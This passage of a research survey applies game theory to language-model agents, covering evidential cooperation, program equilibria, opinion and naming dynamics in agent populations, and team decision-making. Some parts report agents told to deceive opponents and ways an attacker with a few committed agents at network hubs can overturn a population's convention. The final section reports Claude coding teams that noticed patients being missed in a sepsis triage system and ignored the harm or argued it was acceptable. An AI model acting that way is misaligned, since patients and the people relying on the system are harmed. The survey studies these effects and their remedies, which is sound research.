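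The theory also offers a reason to expect agents to be similar. Following Occam's razor, these agents give more prior probability to universes with shorter programs. If it takes 1,000 bits to describe one agent, it takes about 2,000 to describe two unrelated ones, but only slightly more than 1,000 to describe two identical ones. Meulemans and colleagues proved that under such a prior, an agent's beliefs about itself and about its environment are never independent, whatever programming language is used to measure program length.

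They take this as a reason for a large α, but it is not a strong reason. Each pair of copies gets far more weight than each pair of different agents, but there are also far more pairs of different agents. The theorem shows that some agents and environments are extremely similar under the prior, but it does not show that a given opponent is likely to be a copy.

### From defection to cooperation

One of their examples is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma between two such agents, each of which cares only about the current round. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, an agent does better to cooperate once it thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy.

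Because the two agents are in fact identical, they always make the same move, though neither knows this at first. Let m be the probability that a stranger would have made the moves seen so far. A copy would certainly have made them. Bayes' rule then gives

P(copy) = α / (α + (1 − α)m)

Suppose that α is 10%, that 5% of strangers always defect, and that among the rest, the share still defecting halves every round. The agents start by defecting. After one, two, three and four rounds of mutual defection, the probability of a copy rises to 17%, 28%, 40% and 50.4%. From the fifth round on, both cooperate. The run of mutual defection leads them to cooperate because strangers would have been unlikely to keep it up for so long.

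If 20% of strangers always defected, m would never fall below 0.2, so the probability of a copy would never rise above 36% and the agents would defect for ever. The same theory therefore predicts lasting cooperation or lasting defection, depending on a prior that an outside observer can't see.

### Embedded equilibria

In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs about universes, and what happens never contradicts those beliefs. In an embedded equilibrium, all agents also share one description of how their policies are related, and each uses it to work out what the others would do if it acted differently.

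| Equilibrium | What an agent assumes about the others if it acts differently | Can both cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma? |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | They keep their policies | No |
| Correlated | They still obey their own recommendations | No |
| Embedded | They may change too, as the shared description implies | Yes |
| Subjective embedded | Whatever its own beliefs imply | Yes |

If both agents are certain to cooperate, it isn't obvious what "if I defected" means, because defecting has probability zero. Meulemans and colleagues solve this by taking a limit. Suppose that both agents cooperate with probability 1 − δ and both defect with probability δ, and let δ shrink to zero. However small δ is, an agent that learns it has defected can conclude that the other has too. Its payoff is then 1 from defecting and 3 from cooperating (with the payoffs used earlier), so mutual cooperation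 is an equilibrium. But if δ were instead the probability that only one agent defects, the defector's payoff would be 5 and mutual cooperation would no longer be an equilibrium. The stability of cooperation therefore depends on what each agent believes the other would do if it defected, even though neither ever defects.

The main convergence theorem is the counterpart of Kalai and Lehrer's. The agents play an infinitely repeated game and see all past actions. They must have a grain of truth about the universe they live in and give every possible history and action positive probability. Then for any ε there is a round after which, with probability greater than 1 − ε, they play an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium, in which their policies are best responses to beliefs that are within ε of the truth about how play will continue. If all the agents have the same beliefs, play also approaches that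 of an approximate embedded equilibrium. If their beliefs about themselves and about others are independent, the result reduces to Kalai and Lehrer's, and they approach a Nash equilibrium.

To supply the grain of truth, Meulemans and colleagues extended reflective oracles to universes. They also introduced an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, which answers questions about its own forecasts. It ignores programs that never finish, whereas a reflective oracle gives them arbitrary outputs. But all agents must share one prior, and each can ask only a limited number of questions before acting, which limits how far ahead it can plan. They constructed a case where this kind of limit matters, in which an agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead never approaches its best response, even though it has a grain of truth.

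### Reading the other agent's code

Agents can also cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma without evidential reasoning if each can read the other's program. Moshe Tennenholtz analysed such open-source games in 2004. Each player submits a program, which receives the other program's source code and then chooses an action. The programs form a program equilibrium if no player can gain by submitting a different one.

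The simplest cooperative example is a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 3. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1. A causal decision theorist can accept this reasoning because changing one's program causes the other program to act differently, whereas the agent's choice in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma has no effect on the twin's. The drawback of requiring identical code is that a single extra space in one program would make both defect, so a practical program has to judge what the other program will do instead.

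Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models can make such judgements in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*. They gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the names of the strategies were hidden, and 84% when every name in the code was scrambled. All models were less accurate on strategies that use randomness. The test covers only part of what a player needs to know, because it doesn't distinguish a program that always cooperates, which can be exploited without retaliation, from one that plays tit-for-tat, which can't.

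In a second experiment, Kimi-K2 agents wrote programs for ten successive matches, each a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Before each new match, the agents could study the opponent's previous program, and during play their programs could read the opponent's current one. Some agents were told to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. The programs read each other's code most in the first match and much less afterwards. They also became simpler and came to resemble tit-for-tat. By the end, the agents were mostly using the shared history that any repeated game provides, rather than the transparency that distinguishes program equilibrium.

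Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then applied the replicator equation to the average payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable. In the Coin Game, where two players move around a grid and can take coins that make the other player lose points, the plain payoff maximisers took over from every starting mix. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner call the outcomes approximate program equilibria, which is generous because a program equilibrium has to withstand every possible program, and these populations faced only two other kinds of agent. Both games also had only two players, who could read all of each other's code. A language model that acts directly, without writing a program first, has no short code for others to read.

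### The causal theorist's reply

A causal theorist would say that the evidential agent confuses good news with good results. Its twin's move is either already settled or being settled elsewhere, so cooperating is certain to lower the agent's payoff by 1 or 2. Meulemans and colleagues answer that causal theory treats a decision as an intervention from outside the system. An embedded agent's deliberation is part of the system it predicts, so it predicts worse if it ignores what its choice reveals. They proved that, averaged over universes drawn from the agent's prior, an agent that takes similarity into account predicts at least as well as one that doesn't. But the causal theorist can accept this, because an agent's choice can help predict its twin's move without affecting it.

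The dispute matters less to someone who designs agents, because a designer who installs one policy in both copies causes both moves. Cooperation then earns 3 per copy and defection 1 under either theory. The theories disagree about what an agent should do if it chooses for itself after being copied. An evidential agent does better than a causal one against a true twin, but worse if it overestimates the similarity. If it expects a match with probability 0.9 but faces a causal agent, it cooperates and gets 0, while the causal agent defects and gets 5.

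The two kinds of reasoning can also produce identical behaviour. Meulemans and colleagues describe an ordinary Bayesian agent that is unsure how its environment works and suspects that the environment copies its moves. If its suspicion is strong enough, this agent also cooperates with its twin, because it falsely believes that its cooperation causes the twin's. Watching two agents cooperate therefore doesn't reveal whether they reason evidentially.

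### How much the theory allows

When agents are unsure of their payoffs, almost any behaviour can be a subjective equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues proved that in any environment, any set of policies that don't randomise is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some beliefs. The same is true of subjective equilibria among ordinary Bayesian agents. An agent might cooperate for ever with a defector, earning 0 a round, because it believes any change would be catastrophic and never tests that belief. The folk theorem allows a narrower range of outcomes, since it excludes payoffs that low.

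Self-prediction can make the trap worse, because the agent may take its own change of course as evidence that it lives in a bad universe. More exploration would correct such beliefs, but random exploration can be dangerous, and Meulemans and colleagues leave its extension to embedded agents for future work. So the theory can't usefully predict the outcome without knowledge of the agents' priors, but it does predict that agents with more reason to think they are facing a copy should cooperate more.

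The ideal agents are also impossible to run on any computer. Their predictions of one another agree only because they all consult the same oracle, which has in effect already solved the game. Meulemans and colleagues expect any practical approximation to lack a grain of truth, and don't know whether the benefits would then fade gradually or disappear. They liken the ideal agents to language models, which also predict a single sequence containing both their own actions and what they observe. But language models learn by adjusting their weights on batches of text, while the ideal agents learn by Bayesian updating over universes. Meulemans and colleagues did not test whether the resemblance affects behaviour.

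There is little direct evidence that language models reason this way. In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues found that more capable models tended to favour evidential decision theory when asked about dilemmas of this type, but a model that endorses a theory in an answer may not act on it in a game. In the road experiment described earlier, the warned copies of GPT-5.4 mini in effect predicted that the others would do the opposite of what they did themselves. This is only weak evidence against similarity reasoning, because an agent that takes the others for human drivers has no particular reason to expect them to act as it does.

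A better test would tell a model how often its opponent has matched the choices of players like it, and vary that rate. The rate would be the same whether those players had cooperated or defected. A causal agent would ignore it. An evidential agent would switch from defecting to cooperating at a rate of 5/7, or at 3/4 if the payoff for a lone defector rose from 5 to 6. This change in the threshold is the more informative part of the test, because language models often cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma anyway, and a model that cooperated out of habit would have no reason to change its threshold.

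## Can the behaviour of a large population be computed from one agent's responses?

In a population of thousands, no agent could reason about each of the others, and no analyst could follow them all. Mean-field models replace the other agents with a summary of what they do, such as the share that chose each action. In one kind, called a mean-field game, every agent has a utility and picks the policy that is best given this summary. In the other, borrowed from statistical physics, the analyst measures how often an agent makes each choice in each situation, then computes what many such agents would do together, without using utility. Predicting output in the two-server task from the rate at which agents chose A was a small calculation of this second kind.

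### Best responses to a crowd

Minyi Huang and colleagues introduced mean-field games in 2006, and Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions did so in 2007. Makkar, Unger and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations*, define them for agents that all face the same task over a fixed number of steps. Write J(π, η) for the expected total reward of one agent that follows policy π while everyone else follows η. The population is so large that one agent's choice of π has no effect on the crowd. A policy η* is an equilibrium if

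J(π, η*) ≤ J(η*, η*) for every policy π

so η* must be a best response to the crowd that η* itself produces. Makkar and colleagues prove that such a policy exists when there are finitely many states and actions and when rewards and transitions vary continuously with the crowd's behaviour.

Suppose every driver on the two equal roads discussed earlier takes road one with probability 0.6. The travel times are then 0.6 on road one and 0.4 on road two, and a driver's average travel time is 0.52. A single driver who always took road two would have a travel time of 0.4, so the policy is not an equilibrium, and the difference of 0.12 measures how far it is from one. The difference is zero when the probability is 0.5.

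A summary of the crowd can be much smaller than a full description. The delivery network that Makkar and colleagues use as a test has 25 origin-destination pairs with 16 routes each, or 400 combinations. Delays depend only on the traffic on 56 links, so 56 numbers are enough to summarise the crowd.

Like the stag hunt, a mean-field game can have several equilibria. Measured responses can settle which one a particular language model will reach.

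### A population as a magnet

Physicists who study opinions often represent a yes-or-no opinion as +1 or −1, like the spin of an atom in a magnet (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, *Opinion dynamics*, 2026). *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2025; published in *Science Advances* in 2026) tested this approach on ten language models. Half of the agents in each group started with opinion "k" and half with "z". At each step, one randomly chosen agent received a list of everyone else's current opinions and replied with the one it supported. It had no memory, no reward and no instruction to agree. Because models are often biased towards one letter, the researchers kept swapping the two letters at random.

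Let m be the share of agents with the first opinion minus the share with the second. For every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, the probability of choosing the first opinion was close to

P(m) = ½ × [1 + tanh(βm)]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β is the majority force. At β = 0 the agent in effect tosses a coin. At β = 2, an agent that sees a 60–40 split joins the majority 69% of the time.

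This is equivalent to the logit formula from quantal response equilibrium. An agent with λ = β that received a payoff of m for choosing the first opinion and −m for choosing the second would choose between them with the same probabilities. An economist could therefore add utility to the model, but would have to infer it from the choices, because the agents in the experiment received no payoff for agreeing.

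When an agent updates, its new opinion is on average tanh(βm). In a large group, m therefore drifts towards tanh(βm) and comes to rest only where

m = tanh(βm)

Zero always solves this equation. If β is below 1, it is the only solution. In that case tanh(βm) is smaller than m for every positive m, so any majority shrinks to zero. If β is above 1, tanh(βm) is larger than m when m is small, so a chance majority grows until it reaches another solution. With β = 1.5 that solution is about 0.86, a split of 93 to 7. The Curie–Weiss model of a magnet uses the same equation, with β as the inverse of temperature. The magnet's spins point in all directions when it is hot, and most of them line up when it cools below a critical temperature.

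A strong majority is still short of unanimity. When β is large, an agent in a nearly unanimous group picks the other opinion with a probability of about exp(−2β), so a group of N agents has about N × exp(−2β) dissenters at any moment. Complete agreement will come quickly only if this number is around 1 or less, which requires

β ≥ ½ ln N

De Marzo and colleagues derive this threshold from the size of random fluctuations. The time to reach agreement grows with the logarithm of N above the threshold and exponentially with N below it, so a large group below the threshold will in practice never agree completely. With β fixed at 2, a group of 50 has about one dissenter on average and a group of 1,000 has about 20.

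They also found that in most of the models β falls as the group grows. The largest group that can agree completely is the one at which the falling β meets the rising threshold:

| Model | Estimated group limit |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | About 30 |
| GPT-4o | About 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | About 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Above 1,000, the largest size tested |

According to the magnet equation, about 96% of agents still agree at Llama's limit and about 99% at GPT-4o's. Groups therefore stop being unanimous at these sizes, but they become disordered only at larger sizes, if β drops below 1.

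De Marzo and colleagues note that the strongest models can coordinate in groups larger than about 200, which anthropologists consider the limit for informal human groups. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, urges caution about the comparison, because people coordinate through relationships, language and institutions, while these agents saw only a list of choices.

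It isn't clear why β falls. De Marzo and colleagues gave the models lists of letters and asked for the most frequent one. With nearly balanced lists of 501 letters, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which can't follow a majority even in small groups, was right 80% of the time, and GPT-4o was right 76% of the time. The researchers conclude that the social wording of the prompt matters and that counting ability doesn't explain the limits. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, attributes the limits to a failure to detect weak majorities in long lists. Both explanations could be right, since a model might count carefully when asked for a count but only roughly when asked for an opinion.

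### The naming game

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that have a memory and never see the whole group. In its naming game, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words at the same time. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they differ. Each agent remembers its last five encounters, including its own word and its partner's. Each agent is prompted to maximise its own points, with no mention of a population.

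Running a language model for every choice would be too slow for large populations, so Flint and colleagues measured the policy once. Before a language model writes its next word, it gives every candidate word a score w. The logit formula turns the scores of the two allowed words into probabilities, with w replacing expected utility and 1/T replacing λ, where T is the temperature.

An encounter has four possible outcomes, so there are 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 possible memories. A table records the probability of each word for each memory. A simulated agent looks up its current memory in the table and draws a word at random according to those probabilities.

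The shortcut seems sound. In the preprint of the same paper, Flint and colleagues (2025) compared the table with 1,000 ordinary answers for each of 64 memories. The table and the answers differed at the 5% significance level for four of the 64 memories, about as many as chance alone would produce.

For a very large population, an equation replaces the simulation. Let xₖ be the share of agents with memory k, and let Pₖ(i, j) be the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. Then

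dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

The first term subtracts agents with memory k as they take part in new encounters, and the double sum adds agents whose memory is k after an encounter. The points matter only because they appear in the prompt and may affect the measured probabilities.

A simplified agent shows how a group can overturn the preference of its members. Suppose that it says A three times in four when its memory is empty, repeats the first word it hears, and from then on remembers the last two words it heard. If they were the same, it says that word. If they were different, it says A only 30% of the time. When a share a of a very large population says A, an agent has heard A twice with probability a² and one of each with probability 2a(1 − a). The share that says A next is therefore

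a² + 0.3 × 2a(1 − a) = a − 0.4a(1 − a)

This is always less than a, so A dies out, even though every agent started with a clear preference for it.

When two such agents play only with each other, they settle on A about 59% of the time. They often both say A in the first round and never hear anything else, so their initial preference matters more than their response to a mixed history. In a large population, almost every agent soon has a mixed history, and how agents respond to it determines the outcome.

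Flint and colleagues found three such effects with real language models:

| Effect | Model | Agent with an empty memory | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplified preference | Llama 3.1 70B | Leans towards "Mexican" over "American" | Settles on "Mexican" more often than the lean implies |
| New preference | GPT-4o | Neutral between "White" and "African" | Usually settles on "African" |
| Reversed preference | Llama 3.1 70B | Prefers "straight" to "gay" | Usually settles on "gay" in groups of six or more |

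The standard theoretical naming game, in which an agent's bias never changes, predicts only the amplification. Populations of different models can also converge on different words even when their single agents have very similar preferences. For example, when the choice was between "her" and "his", populations of Qwen's QwQ-32B and Microsoft's Phi-4 converged on "her", while populations of GPT-4o and Llama converged on "his".

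The group's behaviour can be computed from one agent's responses, but testing the agent with an empty memory supplies only one of the 1,365 numbers required. The rest describe how the agent responds to histories it would acquire in a group.

### Why larger groups become certain

In GPT-4o populations, "African" won 60% of runs with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100, and all runs with 1,000. Every pair of words showed the same trend, but the population size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents, for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for Qwen choosing between "Black" and "White".

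Random variation explains the trend. If agents are equally likely to say either word at first, the share saying A in a group of ten typically differs from 50% by about 16 percentage points, which may be enough to decide the outcome. In a group of 10,000, the share typically differs by half a point, and the population follows the path that the rate equation predicts.

Flint and colleagues used the equation to check which outcomes are stable, meaning that a population close to agreement on a word returns to it after a small disturbance. For most combinations of model and word pair, agreement is stable either on the winning word alone or on both words. When both are stable, the word a population settles on depends on where it starts. All agents start with empty memories, so large populations of the same model start from practically the same point and settle on the same word.

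"Certain" here means certain to win if the population agrees at all. Large Llama populations never agreed on "old" or "young", or on "less" or "more". The equation explains the failure for "less" and "more", because agreement on either word is unstable and the population keeps moving away from it.

### Two findings about size

Flint and colleagues found that larger groups are more predictable, while De Marzo and colleagues found that they lose consensus. The experiments differ in several ways that bear on this:

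| | Flint and colleagues | De Marzo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What an agent sees | One partner's word per encounter | Every other agent's current opinion |
| What it remembers | Its last five encounters | Nothing |
| Reward for agreeing | Yes, with the current partner | None |
| Preference for one option | Kept | Cancelled by swapping names |
| How its responses change in a larger group | Not at all | The majority force usually weakens |
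| What counts as consensus | 98% of recent encounters match | Every agent agrees |

The most important difference is whether the prompt changes with the size of the population. An agent in the naming game receives the same kind of prompt in a population of ten as in one of 10,000, so its table of responses stays the same and a larger population only averages out the noise. In the opinion experiment, each additional agent adds a line to the prompt, and the responses change.

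The definition of consensus matters too. If consensus means that 98% of encounters match, about 99% of agents must use the same word. Agents with a majority force of 3 would meet that standard in a group of any size, because only about one in 400 dissents at a time. If consensus means full agreement, these agents would not reach it quickly in groups of more than about 400.

The two findings also concern different outcomes, one being which word wins and the other whether everyone agrees. De Marzo and colleagues removed any preference between the options, so chance decides the winner at every group size. A large group with β below 1 is quite predictable because it stays close to an even split.

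The majority force may not always weaken as a group grows. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models and found that β was stable or rose slightly between 20 and 500 agents. The agents again saw everyone's opinion, so a long list of opinions doesn't by itself weaken the force. But the prompt used "AI agents" instead of "friends", and the opinions had meanings, so the change may not be due to the newer models. Even if β is constant, complete agreement becomes harder as a group grows, because the threshold of ½ ln N rises.

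### Populations stuck on the option they disfavour

The later study by De Marzo and colleagues covered nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, and added a bias h towards one option:

P(m) = ½ × [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

When β = 2 and h = 0.2, an agent that sees an even split chooses the favoured option 69% of the time, and a group that starts evenly split usually ends up with a majority for that option. But m = −0.87 also solves the equilibrium equation, so a group that starts with most agents choosing the other option can stay that way, with 94% of them choosing an option that each would usually reject if the others were evenly split. At the same β, this equilibrium disappears once h exceeds about 0.27, because the bias then outweighs the influence of the majority.

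The researchers measured β and h from single choices and calculated which populations could be trapped. They then tested 20 pairs of opinions for each model, starting groups with 95% of agents on the disfavoured side. The calculated boundary separated the groups that stayed on that side from those that moved to the favoured one. Traps were possible for more than 60% of the pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and about 30% with GPT-5 mini.

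The same equation predicts how many stubborn agents, which never change their opinion, are needed to tip a group. With β = 2 and no bias, it predicts about 19 for every 100 ordinary agents. Across the nine models, the observed tipping points followed the predictions closely on average, though individual cases varied. In one group of 50 Gemma agents, 35 stubborn agents changed the majority view on a question about sex and gender, and the new view persisted after they left. Even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect on a question about renewable energy versus fossil fuels.

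This is better evidence than a good fit to past data, because the tipping points were not used to estimate β or h. An attacker could also exploit the way the agents respond to the opinions they see, since a few accounts that post often could have the same effect as a larger number of stubborn agents.

### Who meets whom

All these calculations assume that any agent can meet, or see, any other. Itkin argues that what agents see determines whether one average agent can represent a population. The error of this approximation shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of agents, if everyone reacts to the same population-wide signal, but it stops shrinking if agents react to their neighbours or their own community.

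The approximation can fail even without a network when agents' responses are strongly curved. In a simulated economy with decisions copied from the language model DeepSeek, Itkin gave each agent its own slightly distorted signal. The error in predicting how much the agents worked stayed at about 0.018 as the number of agents rose from 100 to 3,200, because the average of the agents' responses differs from the response to the average signal.

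In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed between 1,000 and 100,000 of the agents from the naming game on networks where they could meet only their neighbours. They used a fully connected network, one in which every agent has four neighbours, one in which a few hubs have up to 100, and one intermediate between the last two.

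In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and words that always reached consensus, the network did not change which word usually won. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. In one of them, "she" beat "he" in 95% of runs with 1,000 agents and in all runs with more when every agent could meet every other. When each agent had only four neighbours, "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000 agents and all runs with 100,000. For this pair, a forecast that ignored the network would therefore give "she" a higher probability of winning as the population grew, but would be wrong more often for agents with four neighbours.

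Sparse networks slowed agreement for three of the four models, by as much as 12 times for one pair of words. But Llama populations that never settled on "old" or "young" when everyone could meet did so in every run when each agent had four neighbours. When Passaro and colleagues reshuffled the neighbours before every encounter, the populations again failed to agree. Agreement therefore depended on repeated meetings with the same few partners, which the mean-field equation leaves out because it treats each encounter as a meeting of strangers.

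The researchers then tested how easily an attacker could overturn an established word. They replaced some agents with committed ones that always say the other word, and looked for the smallest share that flipped the population in at least half of the runs. In populations of 10,000, the median shares were:

| Position of the committed agents | Network with large hubs | More even network |
|---|---|---|
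| Most connected positions | 3% | 6% |
| Random positions | 16% | 13% |
| Least connected positions | 35% | 15% |

An attacker who can choose the hubs needs about a sixth as many agents as one who can't. A fully connected population has no hubs, so testing such a population would not reveal this weakness.

Tests in which every agent can meet every other can also overstate how well a population resists randomly placed attackers. With Phi-4, attackers had to make up a median of 29% of agents to overturn the favoured word when all agents could meet, but 13% when each agent had four neighbours. With Llama, the share rose from 24% to 31%, so no single correction applies to all models. In some Llama populations, agreement on the disfavoured word collapsed without any attackers.

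The content of an opinion can matter more than the network. In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025), an 80% majority that said "No" won every run on all ten networks tested. When the majority said "Yes", the minority survived on several networks.

### What has to be measured

The naming game needs only 1,365 measurements because its agents choose between two words and have a short memory. With three words, the number rises to 66,430. In *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026), agents choose among three meaningless labels and remember the last 20 they heard, which allows about 3.5 billion different full memories. That is too many to measure, so a forecast would need a formula to estimate the unmeasured responses. Passaro and colleagues add that more options create indirect routes from one convention to another, which can change how difficult an attack is.

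All the agents in a population also ran on the same model, and Flint and colleagues leave mixed populations for later work. The four models they used are well behind today's best, and the prompt required an answer before any reasoning. When a model reasons first, its answer depends on what it has just written, so researchers can't read the probabilities from a single set of scores and would have to estimate each one from repeated runs.

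The agents' choices also had no important consequences. Öz notes that the opinion experiment had no correct answer and no practical result. The naming game awards points, but neither word is better than the other. An agent with evidence that one option is worse might resist a majority more strongly, so its β would have to be measured again for that task.

Rewording the prompt can have a similar effect. De Marzo and colleagues tested five versions of their prompt on three models. GPT-4 Turbo responded similarly to all five, but Llama 3 70B's responses no longer followed the tanh curve for two of them. Llama 3 70B's group limit of about 30 may therefore not apply to agents with different instructions.

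## Who is the decision-maker when agents work as a team or advise many users?

A game begins with a list of players. So far each AI agent has usually counted as one, but that is a modelling choice. Suppose a company runs both agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma and keeps their combined earnings. If each agent is a player that maximises only its own payoff, both defect and the company earns 2. If the company is the only player, it chooses among four joint actions and picks mutual cooperation, which pays 6. These two descriptions predict opposite behaviour, even though the software could be identical. Choosing the players is harder when one model advises thousands of people who deal with one another, because the players could be the people, the copies of the model or the firm that trains it.

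### One goal, separate knowledge

Team theory falls between the theory of a single decision-maker and game theory. The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner set it out in a 1972 book, defining a team as a group whose members all want the same outcome but see different facts and control different actions. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011) applies the idea to software agents and calls this definition "bare-bones" because it requires no joint commitment or mutual belief.

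Member i observes yᵢ, which depends on the state of the world s, and follows a rule δᵢ that turns this observation into an action. The team chooses all the rules together to maximise

E[u(δ₁(y₁), …, δₙ(yₙ), s)]

where every member has the same u. The best set of rules is a Nash equilibrium, because a change that helped one member would help them all. But some equilibria are not the best set of rules. If two stag hunters share their catch, both hunting hare is still an equilibrium, since it pays 6 in total and a lone switch to stag would cut this to 4. A team that chose its rules together would hunt stag and get 8.

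The theory gives a way to calculate the value of a message. Suppose that a contract is safe to sign only if two clauses are both acceptable, and that each is acceptable with probability 1/2, independently. One agent has read the first clause. Another has read the second and must decide whether to sign. If the second clause is unacceptable, the deciding agent correctly refuses. If it is acceptable, the agent can only guess, with a 50% chance of being right, so it decides correctly 75% of the time overall. A message about the first clause raises this to 100%. If a right decision adds 1 to the team's utility and a message subtracts c, always sending the message is worthwhile when c is below 0.25. The deciding agent does better to ask only when the second clause is acceptable. This halves the expected loss of utility from messages, so they are worthwhile whenever c is below 0.5.

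Three predictions follow for a team that uses the best rules. It can't do better than a single agent that has all the facts and controls all the actions, and it does equally well if messages are free and unlimited. Extra information never makes the team do worse, because members can ignore it. The best pattern of communication depends on who knows what.

*TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared these idealised conditions with the behaviour of eight language models. It took decisions from legal, financial, medical and software documents and identified a minimal set of facts sufficient to make each one. The success rate was 22.9 percentage points lower when these facts were split among several agents, whom a coordinator questioned one at a time, than when one agent had them all. It fell by another 19.9 points when the agents had to find their facts in source documents. Limits on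 message length explain some of the loss. On two sets of legal tasks, raising the limit from 32 to 128 tokens (short pieces of text) increased GPT-5.5's success rate from 55.3% to 78.6%, though a limit of 256 brought no further gain.

The prediction that extra information never hurts failed badly. In one test with tax problems, some agents had documents to read but none of the key facts, and they sent messages like the other agents. The team succeeded 21.2% of the time, but this rose to 68.9% when the researchers deleted those agents' messages and reran the final decision. A team with the best rules would have ignored the useless messages. Park and colleagues could not tell whether the messages' length or content lowered the success rate.

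The prediction about communication patterns did better. On financial tasks, agents scored 17.8 points higher when they spoke in turn than when a coordinator called on them, if each agent held one fact. The gap was 31.4 points when one agent held all but one of the facts, because the coordinator's narrow questions drew out only part of what that agent knew.

Team theory assumes the best rules are known, but finding them can be computationally intractable. *Deep Teams* (2019) concludes that a big gap between theory and practice remained after nearly 60 years of research. Training may narrow that gap. Park and colleagues rewarded a small Qwen model only for the quality of its team's final decision. Its average score on new four-agent financial tasks rose from 25.5% to 40.8%. In the run they examined, the share of cases in which every agent spoke rose from 62.5% to 82.5%.

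### A problem that belongs to nobody

Team theory attributes a team's shortfall to what its members don't know and can't tell one another. That doesn't fully explain the results in *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked Claude models to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either one agent did all the work, or a manager divided it among eight coders. All nine agents in the team used the same model and could run the shared code to see how the finished system performed.

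The task set two goals that could not both be met. The software had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people, which raised the average cost to at least $1,445. Staying within $1,000 meant treating at most 14 people and missing at least half of the cases. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases caught. In a second task, which involved recommending news, it was the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

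| Model | Points lost by the team, sepsis | Points lost by the team, news |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |

The most capable model, Mythos Preview, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. So neither testing a single agent nor testing a team of its copies on a different task predicts how the team will behave.

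A lower safety score is not necessarily a mistake, because software that treats fewer patients also saves money. We could use team theory to call it a mistake only if we knew how much the team valued each goal. But the single agent and the team ran on the same model and had the same goals, so treating the team as one decision-maker doesn't explain why the team would prefer such a different balance between them.

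Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which agents that would deal with a problem when working alone fail to do so in a group. A language model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the complete system on real data, whether any had noticed that it was missing sepsis cases, and whether any had tried to fix it. Teams of Mythos Preview agents did each of these less often than single agents. Coding agents that noticed harm sometimes left it to another agent, argued that it was acceptable or ignored it.

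Averaged over the five models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team on the sepsis task. Controlling for testing, noticing and fixing in a regression reduced the gap to 4 points, so these behaviours statistically explain 84% of it. On the news task they explain 16%, which is not statistically significant. The 84% is not a causal estimate, because the researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them at random.

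The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system and to make one of the eight coders a safety lead with authority to change any file. This brought all five models back to the single-agent range on the sepsis task, but left Opus 4.6 about 8 points short on the news task. Appointing a lead without the specification was less reliable. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, and neither did telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety. The specification seems to have made each coder more cautious, though it didn't make agents test more. All the models were Claude models, so the remedy may not work for others.

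### Why existing theories did not predict the gap

Game theory has a standard model of people leaving a task to one another, the volunteer's dilemma, which the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described in 1985. Everyone gets a benefit b if at least one of n players acts, and each player who acts pays a cost c. In the symmetric equilibrium, each player acts with a probability p that makes acting and waiting equally good:

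(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = c/b

If c is a tenth of b, a lone player always acts, but nine players each act with probability 0.25, so nobody acts in 7.5% of cases. The model predicts the direction of the sepsis result. But inaction could explain Mythos Preview's 59-point drop only if nobody acted in at least 59% of runs, which requires c to be more than about 60% of b. The model also treats the agents as nine players who each want to avoid effort, although their instructions gave them no private goals.

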